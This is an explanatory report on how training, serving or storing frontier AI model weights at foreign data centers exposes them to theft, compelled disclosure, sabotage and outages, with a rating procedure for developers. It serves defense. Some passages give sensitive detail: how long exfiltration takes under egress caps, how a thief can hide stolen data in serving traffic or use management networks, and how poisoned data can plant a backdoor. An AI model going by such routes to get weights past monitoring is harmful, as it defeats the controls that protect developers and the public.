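# Training, serving or storing AI models abroad: what each exposes to theft of the weights

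## What model weights are and why developers want to run them abroad

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture, the fixed structure those numbers fit into, can run the model. AI developers now want more electricity than they can quickly get at home, and governments and companies elsewhere are offering them large sites with a power supply. A developer with such an offer has to decide which of its work may run there, and much of that decision depends on what a thief or the host government could take.

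Abu Dhabi has one of the biggest such sites. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the United Arab Emirates is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American technology companies, and the first 200 megawatts should come online in 2026. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, controls G42, the Emirati AI firm leading the project, so the landlord and the host state's security services are close to being the same party.

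Developers go abroad mainly to get power sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the finances of data centers country by country and found that the wait for power matters more than its price or the local taxes. Permits at home are also a growing problem. In a Gallup poll cited in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. Gulf states also bring capital, and a data center close to its users can respond to them faster, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes. The war with Iran has since cast doubt on whether building in the Gulf is faster, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

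### One model, from first run to retirement

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the stages that follow from this.

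Pre-training comes first and uses the most data. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The weights are held in the memory of those chips and change at every step. Because hardware fails during such long runs, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one moment, often with the extra data needed to resume. A long run therefore produces many checkpoints, and the later ones are close to the finished model.

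Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task (rollouts), a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from making models larger. A thief who got only the base model would therefore miss a good part of what makes the final one valuable.

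The developer then serves the model, which engineers call inference, by loading copies of the finished weights onto many machines. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface without receiving the weights. The developer's own staff use the model in the same way, sometimes long before the public does.

Developers still have to store and guard a model's weights after retiring it, though the weights are less valuable to thieves once newer models have overtaken them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the company's first model to go through its full retirement process.

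Only some activities need the model weights in plaintext, meaning unencrypted. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) among the operations that require direct access to the weights. Storage does not require this access, so stored weights can stay encrypted until someone wants to run the model.

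### Why thieves want the weights

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use a copy, a thief needs the model's architecture, which might be inferable from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, points out that a competitor could also fine-tune the stolen model or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost.

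A thief can also use the model without following the developer's rules. Many of a model's safeguards are learned in training and stored in the weights, so someone who holds the weights can remove them with further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes an adversary removing the safeguards and redistributing the unrestricted model at scale, and warns that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage.

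"Years" is probably the upper end. A thief gets a snapshot of one model, without the people who made it or the experiments that would lead to the next one, and the snapshot loses value each time the original developer improves on it. The loss is worst when nobody outside the company has used the model yet, because rivals then gain something they could not have bought or imitated.

A rival can imitate a model instead of stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires only access to the outputs, a rival can do it through the model's public interface wherever the servers are. Keeping the weights at home therefore does little to prevent distillation, but the choice of site does affect the risk that the weights themselves are stolen.

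### Why large files are easier to guard than ideas

Weights are unusually awkward to steal. The files for a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its time) run to terabytes, and RAND argues that this size makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Few people need to read the full weights, even though many use the model every day, so a developer can give them an interface that allows use but resists copying. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more employees have to know it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, says algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they can be just a couple of lines of code.

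This advantage holds mainly against theft over a network, where defenders can monitor the outgoing connection or cap how much data leaves. It protects much less against a person in the building, because a few terabytes fit on a portable drive. For a site abroad, physical access to the machines therefore matters more than the file size alone would suggest.

The usual scale for rating such defenses also comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, which the top cyber powers can run more than 100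 times a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but RAND judged it out of reach in 2024. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out detailed controls for SL5.

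### What changes when the site is abroad

When RAND analyzes state attackers, it mostly assumes a foreign nation is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that organizations in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders will have a significantly harder time protecting weights than its analysis implies. A developer that chooses to send its weights to such a country takes on that added difficulty.

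The host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, so it may not need to hack anything. Brookings cautions that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks, which do not always fit American interests. A state with modest hacking skills might use a court order or a police visit to obtain what only an OC5 operation could steal from a well-defended site in the developer's own country. How much it obtains depends on what the local staff can hand over, which may be very little if the decryption keys are in another country.

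Hosts have reasons not to take a customer's weights. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. A host caught seizing weights would risk losing both the chips and its customers. That risk seems a decent safeguard in ordinary times, but a weaker one in a crisis, when the weights may be worth more to the host than the relationship. The developer's threat to leave also weakens as it builds more data centers in the country. Brookings points out that data centers are expensive to relocate, which gives the host state leverage in a dispute.

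People with physical access to a data center could also steal the weights. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, and how technicians could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman worry most about colocation, where several companies rent racks in the same building and an American developer may have a Chinese tenant inches away. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide, but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Shah and Feldman cite no case of a neighbor stealing weights. A campus built for a single developer would still have contractors on site, though it would have no other tenants.

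A company that rents machines from a cloud provider is also exposed to that provider's security weaknesses, at home or abroad. In October 2026 criminals working without any government's help attacked a cloud provider that hosted machines for Fireworks, a Californian AI infrastructure company, and through it reached Fireworks' development machines. They stole billing records, datasets and other AI-related data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

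A developer that moves abroad loses help it has at home, where police will arrest a bribed technician and an intelligence service may warn it of an operation. Abroad, as Shah and Feldman note, American regulators have no jurisdiction, and most other kinds of help depend on the host's goodwill. If the host is the suspect, the developer may have nobody useful to call. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack weights includes armed break-in and military takeover, which seem far-fetched at a site in Virginia but somewhat more plausible at one in a war zone.

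In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus as a potential target. Missiles destroy computing capacity rather than copy weights, but protecting a campus against them can make theft harder to prevent. Emirati officials now expect to spread the campus over several locations, according to The Straits Times, which would make it harder to destroy but give guards more buildings and cables to watch. This plan is also hard to reconcile with the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which confines each isolated network that holds weights to a single facility and forbids direct network links between them. The standard treats training across several sites as an open question.

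Weights kept in the developer's home country are also at risk. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which concluded that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies themselves could keep weights from state-level attackers. Assessing a foreign site fairly therefore means estimating how much risk it adds to an already uncomfortable level. The added risk may be smaller than it first looks for weights that a capable state could steal from the developer's headquarters, but it grows as the developer's defenses at home improve.

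### Three kinds of site

How much a foreign site adds to the risk of weight theft depends heavily on the work it does. A site that runs full training holds the weights in usable form for weeks or months, along with a growing number of checkpoints. It also holds training code and data, so it exposes some of the small, portable secrets that are hardest to protect. Brookings groups the inference that developers run for their own research with training as sensitive work, because both are used to develop the next model.

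A site that serves finished frontier models needs far less of the developer's know-how, but it has to stay connected to the outside world to answer requests. *CloakLM* observes that developers also tend to spread serving over rented chips and shared, distant data centers, using weights that stay the same across millions of requests. Because the weights don't change, a thief who can smuggle out only a little data at a time can keep going for weeks and still fit the pieces together. The live weights of a training run would change during that time, although its saved checkpoints would not.

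The developer can also limit a foreign site to encrypted files whose keys stay elsewhere, or to models whose theft would do it little harm. The latter include models that anyone can already download, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of those. If the developer is short of power, running less valuable models abroad helps by freeing capacity at home, but storing encrypted files there doesn't, because storage uses hardly any electricity.

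In August 2026, Brookings asked, in effect, which assets and workloads may go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. It expects the answer to depend on who operates the facility, what runs there and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. Brookings left the framework for comparing cases to a series due over the following nine months, so a developer considering an offer in late 2026 has to make the comparison itself.

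## How to rate what a foreign site exposes

To compare offers, a developer has to describe every site in the same terms. An exposure profile does this by recording what a site holds, in what form, for how long, and who could reach it or carry it away. Most of these entries depend on the work that runs at the site, so it makes sense to draw up a profile for each workload the developer might send there before assessing the site's security.

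### Step 1: Mark the activities that need the weights

The rater first lists everything the site will do, including activities that are rarely announced, such as backups, testing and the developer's internal use of the model. The rater then marks each activity that needs direct access to weights and records which model's weights it needs. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older OpenAI post, explains that a thief who compromises the machines that decrypt and deploy the weights can probably take them. Serving customers and doing research both create openings of this kind.

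The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still a preliminary draft, strictly isolates every system that works directly on the weights of a covered model (one the developer has decided needs SL5 protection). These systems, including those for training and inference, run inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network with no internet connection where only approved and signed code may run. Other work, such as running less risky models and the experiments that AI models carry out for researchers, happens on a wider network that can link offices and data centers but also has no internet connection.

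An activity at a foreign site can be rated, then, by whether it would have to run inside the enclave. Cleaning data would not, nor would running a model-written program to test it. Generating rollouts would, because the model has to run to attempt the task. Answering the public's requests would too, but the draft is little help there because it allows no publicly accessible systems anywhere on the network. A site that sells access to a frontier model can therefore use parts of the standard but can't meet it as written. Thiergart, one of the draft's authors, had asked in May 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

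### Step 2: Record seven facts about each artifact

The next step is to list the files that those activities put on the site. The list should include checkpoints, training code, data and saved outputs as well as finished weights, because an adversary could poison a model's inputs or use its outputs for distillation. It should also record seven facts about each file.

Completeness is how much of a working model a thief would get. A thief couldn't get answers from half of a model's layers, but probably could from a checkpoint saved late in training. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and recommends treating systems that store checkpoints as high-privilege. A checkpoint that includes the data needed to resume training can be much larger than the weights alone.

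The entry for the file's form should say whether the file is plaintext or encrypted, and who holds the key. An encrypted file counts as plaintext if its key is stored on a server in the next room. The same file may be encrypted on disk and plaintext in a chip's memory, so the entry has to cover every place where the file exists. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only the AI chip would decrypt the weights, and it would encrypt them again before the host computer could access them. Commercial chips don't yet fully meet these requirements.

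Time on site and the number of copies are easy to underestimate. A serving site may hold dozens of identical copies, and a thief needs only one. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) say in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. A failed drive sent out for repair may carry all or part of a copy. The draft also warns that if an operator doesn't clear a chip's memory properly after a job, the next customer on that chip may find remnants of the data.

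The list of people and software with access probably changes most when a workload moves abroad. It has to include more than employees with a login. Servers contain a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart a machine, change its firmware and control how it boots, independently of the main operating system. Whoever runs the network connecting these controllers has a possible way into the machines, so the list should include the landlord if the landlord runs that network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise at this level can spread across a whole cluster.

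*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of rules for handling more capable models. The post's author read it as a promise to resist corporate spies at Anthropic's cloud providers, and thought the company was probably breaking that promise. A reply to the post argued that the policy didn't cover this threat, and the author disagreed. The provider's staff belong on the list whether or not the policy covers them.

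Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger of the two sets it then used, requires equivalent controls from such providers, including defenses against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. Vetting insiders may be harder abroad. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires thorough background checks and two people present for the most sensitive work, but it lists how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices as an open question.

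A rating should record the site's normal outbound traffic, including its usual rate, peaks, destinations and routes, because a thief can hide in that traffic. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, distinguishes three ways stolen weights can leave: the main network, the management network and covert channels. Limiting traffic only on the main network leaves the other two open.

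The last entry is how long the artifact will stay valuable. Unreleased weights may stay valuable until a rival has an equally good model. Any figure is a guess, but the next step needs an estimate, even a rough one like "about six months".

### Step 3: Do the transfer arithmetic

The size of the weights protects them only if moving them takes longer than they stay valuable, or long enough for someone to notice. That time is the file size divided by the rate at which the thief can get data out. For example, a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). That is 8 terabits, and network speeds are usually measured in bits per second.

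| Rate at which the thief moves data out | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast connection with no limit) | about 13 minutes |
| 4 megabytes per second (all the text a busy site sends) | about 3 days |
| 10 megabits per second | about 9 days |
| 40 kilobytes per second (1% of the busy site's text) | about 9.5 months |

Larger models take proportionally longer to transfer, and Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. A thief can reduce the transfer time by storing each parameter less precisely, but this lowers the model's quality somewhat.

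A volume cap alone can't fully protect a busy site, because the cap has to be high enough to serve its customers. If 20,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, the site sends out a million tokens a second, or 4 megabytes at roughly four bytes of text per token. A cap below 4 megabytes per second would interrupt the service. At that cap, a thief who controlled the whole outflow could steal the weights in three days, but would cut off every customer and get noticed. A patient thief would take a small share of the traffic instead. The theft would take about a month at 10% of the traffic and most of a year at 1%. Whether a thief could get away with either share depends on how well the defenders inspect what leaves.

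To make the theft of 1 TB take a year, a cap would have to limit the site's outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second, or text for some 160 people at once. That might be enough for a research group, but not for a public service. If ten sites hold the same weights, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth from each, so the cap has to apply to their combined output.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for hardware that enforces a hard cap on data leaving each enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody detects a theft attempt. It says this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where that isn't true, the developer needs other controls. The draft standard suggests ways to shrink the outputs, such as leaving a model's intermediate reasoning out of its responses, combining results before sending them, or having the frontier model write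 only a high-level plan that weaker models outside the enclave carry out. These suggestions suit a research site better than one that answers the public. The task force has not yet settled the thresholds.

A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The standard requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, so drives holding weights would routinely leave some sites. The developer then has to rate those courier trips as well.

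Developers use egress limits but publish little about how tight they are. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and presented them as more experimental than its other controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes how they should work: unusual bandwidth use alerts the security systems, which can then block the traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would struggle to remove the weights undetected. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic made the more modest claim that the limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Neither report gives the rate limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

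The limits were still among ten listed controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. It has also built a prototype of air-gapped operations, with no outside network connection, and plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. It focused on how much isolation would reduce productivity and postponed the physical security to match, which is a real gap if the site is abroad.

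OpenAI limits where its research systems can send data by blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, according to its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. This stops a thief from sending weights straight to an unknown server, but not from hiding them in traffic to an approved one. A site needs both kinds of limit. If the host's own engineers run the network equipment, the developer should count the limits as little protection against the host.

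Anthropic's ASL-3 claims also exclude state programs that target the company specifically, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. These exclusions matter abroad because a host government that wanted the weights would be such an attacker and might recruit such insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated state attackers. The company also expects the problem to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies.

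### Step 4: Separate theft from the other harms

A developer with a foreign site risks compelled disclosure, sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. The profile should rate these four harms separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another or even make it worse.

Protecting against theft requires keeping fewer plaintext copies of the weights, allowing fewer people near them and slowing the routes by which they could leave the site. Theft is also the hardest harm to reverse, because a developer can rebuild a data center but can't make a thief delete a stolen copy.

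Compelled disclosure may expose the same file as theft, but it may never set off the developer's alarms, because an employee who obeys a court order is using access that the developer granted. The developer can reduce this risk by ensuring that nobody in the country is able to comply, for instance by keeping the decryption keys elsewhere. Anthropic requires anyone who wants access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. The company introduced this rule to protect against compromised accounts, but it could also make a legal order less effective if the second person were always outside the host state. It wouldn't help if the host state could copy the unencrypted weights directly from the machines.

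Sabotage means corrupting the weights, the data or the training run rather than stealing the weights. Thiergart argues that the incentive to do this rises steeply when rivals are level, and that even hidden sabotage with a gradual effect could set a developer back substantially. Sabotage may also be hard to recognize. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that produce wrong results without any error message, so a developer could mistake sabotage for bad hardware. The remedies are integrity checks, though these don't prevent copying. Developers can sign checkpoints and repeat some of the computation on trusted machines. For serving, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, which would expose a swapped or altered model.

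A site can lose service because the host cuts the power, a missile hits it, or an attacker floods the model with requests that take a lot of computation to answer. The developer needs spare capacity and copies of its files somewhere else. Those extra copies give thieves more targets, so preparing for an outage can weaken protection against theft. Encrypting the backups and keeping the keys at home removes most of this added risk.

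### How the procedure compares with published threat analyses

Readers can check these steps against three recent analyses of data center security. The analyses cover most of the same topics, but they only partly separate training from serving, and they cover the host state in less depth than a site abroad requires.

The Foundation for American Innovation covers only data centers that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant. It excludes inference, arguing that every added function multiplies the problem. Its main finding is that the usual security standards were not designed for training. They focus on traffic entering and leaving the building, but in a training cluster enormous volumes move between the chips inside, too fast for many ordinary monitoring tools. Someone rating a training site should therefore give less credit to an operator's promise to detect intruders. The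 think tank also wants separate names and response plans for theft, checkpoint poisoning and the manipulation of training data, which supports rating theft and sabotage separately.

The executive summary of the IAPS report does not distinguish AI data centers used for training from those used for serving, but it calls sites outside the West "especially vulnerable". It also highlights side-channel attacks, which measure the hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. The entry for a file's form should account for these attacks, because a site that decrypts files has to use the keys on hardware the host could measure. A site that only stores encrypted files never uses the keys, so its hardware cannot leak them.

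Guo and Tomlinson use one reference design for both training and serving and discuss most threats without distinguishing the two, but they do draw some useful differences. Training reads data in large batches and saves checkpoints often, whereas inference produces many small reads. Copying a whole model might therefore stand out more in a serving site's storage records, although new machines there also load full copies. Serving needs a gateway that accepts outside requests, and attackers can distill the model through it. Training across several data centers needs long-distance links that attackers can target. It also legitimately sends a lot of data out of each site, so a cap on outgoing data low enough to stop theft might stop the training too.

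The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and operating staff to other work. These change most when a developer moves abroad, so a foreign site could follow all of the draft's advice and still be badly exposed to its host. The draft's list of threats has no entry for compelled disclosure, and the executive summaries of the other two reports don't mention it either. The developer has to rate that row from the host's laws and what the local staff could hand over.

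### The rating table

The seven facts shouldn't be added into a single score, because a good entry in one row can't make up for a fatal one in another. A site that holds one copy for one day is still badly exposed if the copy is plaintext and the landlord can take the drive. The rating for theft depends on the easiest route to a complete, usable copy while it is still valuable. It is high if people the host can direct could take such a copy without defeating any control the developer runs, medium if they would have to defeat one, and low if everything they could take would be useless or nearly worthless. Compelled disclosure is rated on the same scale, but counting only the controls that would hold against an order to the local staff. The rating for sabotage and loss of service depends on how much work the developer would lose and how quickly it could notice and recover.

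| | Full training | Serving finished frontier models | Encrypted files or less valuable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complete artifact on site | | | |
| Form, and who holds the keys | | | |
| Time on site | | | |
| Number of copies | | | |
| People and software with access | | | |
| Normal outbound traffic | | | |
| How long it stays valuable | | | |
| Shortest time to remove a full copy | | | |
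| **Theft** | | | |
| **Compelled disclosure** | | | |
| **Sabotage** | | | |
| **Loss of service** | | | |

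## Training a frontier model abroad

A full training run gradually puts almost everything a developer wants to keep secret on one site. The site holds the code and data from the start, then weights that improve for months, and at the end a finished model that nobody outside the company has used.

### What the site holds at each stage

Before the first training step, the developer installs the training code, the data and the settings. The data mixture specifies how much of each kind of material the model will see, and in what order. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The weights are still random numbers, so they aren't worth stealing. But the settings may have taken many smaller experimental runs to find, and a person can read them in a minute.

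During pre-training, checkpoints accumulate in the site's storage. The machines also log how the model's errors fall over time, and a rival could use these logs to learn which choices worked.

Post-training uses selected examples, reinforcement learning tasks and programs that score the model's attempts. While training its coding model Composer 2, Cursor ran a copy of its product's backend so the model could practice with the product's real tools, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The records of the model's attempts, called rollouts, are also worth stealing because a rival could use them for distillation.

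The developer may then use the finished model internally for months before releasing it. One main case in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a developer close to automating AI research. The standard predicts that a model's economic value will come increasingly from that research and less from serving customers. If so, the site would hold the model during the months when it is most valuable to a rival.

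### How many bytes a thief needs

Training needs far more memory per parameter than serving does. In common mixed-precision training, chips do most of the calculations with 2-byte numbers but keep a more precise copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to change a 2-byte number. For each parameter, they also hold a gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment. The optimizer, the algorithm that makes the adjustments, typically keeps two running averages of past gradients.

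| What the chips hold | Bytes per parameter | For 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| The optimizer's two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

Storing each running average in 2 bytes instead of 4 cuts the total to 12 bytes per parameter. Serving needs only the working weights, which take 1 or 2 bytes per parameter. For example, *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model as 247 GB, or about 2 bytes per parameter.

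To resume an interrupted run, the developer needs the full-precision weights and the running averages, which total 12 TB in this example. A thief doesn't need the averages, which are only useful for continuing the same run, and can round the weights to one byte each, leaving a 1 TB file. An alarm set to detect transfers the size of a full checkpoint would therefore have a threshold twelve times the size of the stolen file.

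Sending backups home makes the weights easier to steal. If the developer sends one checkpoint a day in case the site goes down, the link carries about 1.1 gigabits per second on average. A thief who took over the link could send out the 1 TB weights file in two hours at that rate, or in 40 hours by adding only 5% to the normal traffic. Keeping every checkpoint on site avoids this risk, but then a missile could destroy months of work. Sending encrypted drives by courier seems a reasonable compromise if the developer can accept losing a few days of training.

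### Why training is harder to lock down than serving

A serving site can run the same approved software for weeks, so the developer can block all other software. During a training run, however, the code changes. Cursor built its system to accept live code updates, replacing each process without restarting the job. This saves a lot of expensive chip time, but each update is a chance to slip in a few lines that copy the weights. Training could work under the SL5 draft's rule requiring signed code, but fixing a stalled run would take longer.

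Debugging a training run also requires deeper access than repairing a serving system. When a model's errors suddenly jump, an engineer may have to look at individual weights and gradients to find out why, while speed measurements and error logs are often enough to repair a serving system. Frontier runs involve many such engineers, and some need access at night or at short notice. A developer can have them work remotely, but then has to guard the connection for the whole run.

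A training site has no customers. Brookings notes that training depends much less on location than serving does, because nobody is waiting for an answer. The developer can disconnect the site from the internet, move checkpoints by courier and send home little more than logs. It could then cap outgoing data far below what any public service needs. A training site run this way might resist theft over the network better than a serving site would. The harder problems are the number of people with access and code that keeps changing.

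### Tampering with a run

A developer can compare the weights at a serving site with a copy at home, but during training nobody knows in advance what the next weights should be. Signing a checkpoint can't show that the training up to that point wasn't tampered with, so the developer also has to repeat some of the steps to check them.

A very small change can ruin a training run. Cursor's engineers found that replacing exact division with a faster approximation in one number format made training collapse after roughly a hundred reinforcement learning steps. The same kind of shortcut did no visible harm in another format. A saboteur who could change one such setting might waste weeks of computation.

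A saboteur could also let the training run finish but poison the data to give the model a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger. The SL5 draft requires developers to isolate outside data until automated checks and a person have cleared it, but says the best available checks aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers. At a foreign site, someone could also alter the data after the checks, so the machines should verify a signature made in the home country whenever they load a batch.

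Concern about sabotage also affects how the building should be constructed. The draft adapts the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified information, with stricter rules for developers who fear sabotage and the theft of algorithms as well as the theft of weights and keys. A developer has reason to fear all of these at a training site, so the site probably needs to meet the stricter rules, which is much easier to arrange before construction starts.

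### Know-how that leaks along with the weights

In July 2026 RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its report on weights. The paper uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. Some concern pre-training, some post-training, and others running a finished model cheaply. A full training site exposes mainly the insights about training.

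These insights can be worth more than a model. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but using it requires chips, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights work immediately. A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer the weights, while a state with strong AI companies might prefer the method.

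Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from the earlier report on weights, but six are new, including shoulder surfing, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and former employees. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence (spying through people) the most serious threat. A cap on outgoing data would not stop an engineer from passing on details they remember, such as the learning rate.

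The report defines five insight security levels, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5 and add to the protections for weights. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal compartments, so that each team sees only what it needs, and a program to catch insiders. Level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically and imposes strict rules on international travel. Level 5 requires isolated facilities, bans remote work on the insights, and includes on-site living quarters.

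The higher levels are hard to meet at a foreign campus. If engineers who know the training method move to the host country, its intelligence service can approach them outside work. If they run the site remotely, they break the level 5 rule. The developer could reduce what the site reveals by sending compiled programs and ready-mixed data, and by doing all experiments in its own country. This would hide some of the reasoning behind the method, but a capable engineer with full access to the machines could still reconstruct a lot.

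A developer doesn't have to protect weights and insights equally. The report gives the example of pursuing level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which might suit a site that uses well-known methods. The experts disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted they were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states. The intelligence community's view seems the better guide abroad, where the possible attacker may control the surrounding land.

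### Sending only part of the training abroad

A developer might send only pre-training abroad. The site would then hold the base model, but never the finished model, the scoring programs or the rollouts. A criminal might struggle to make money from a base model, but a rival developer could apply its own post-training and get a strong product. States that can break into a well-guarded site may well have such a developer to help, so this split protects least against the most dangerous thieves. Its practical advantage is that the developer only has to transfer the base model home once and can then erase the site's copies.

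Sending only post-training abroad protects the pre-training code and data but exposes more of the model. The developer has to send the whole base model at the start, and the finished model is produced at the foreign site. The weights may be there for less time than in a full training run, but stealing them slowly could work better. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning uses learning rates about a hundredth of those in pre-training, and that each step changes only around 1% of the stored values. Pieces of the weights copied days apart might therefore still make a usable model, although this is a guess.

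The risk of fine-tuning abroad depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning a frontier model for even a day puts all its weights on site for that day. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, so a thief would gain only what Cursor added. But a public starting model makes the small update files valuable, because someone with that model and every update could rebuild the finished one. If the starting model is secret, the updates alone are nearly useless to a thief.

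Some developers fine-tune by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The add-on may be small enough to be copied out without exceeding most caps on outgoing data. If the original model is public, the developer should guard the add-on as closely as it would a full set of weights.

### One run spread over several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place may want to split a training run between home and abroad. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains the usual method, data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the weights and processes its own share of the data, and the sites combine their gradients before each update. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers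 1,000 kilometers apart.

The article also describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites. Connecting them would add less than 1% to construction costs, but every site would hold the full weights, so a thief could choose the one with the weakest security. The links could send data the size of the whole 72-trillion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second, so no useful cap on data transfer would be possible.

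Newer methods need much less traffic. In Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for a while and exchanges pieces of the model with a central machine in the background. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

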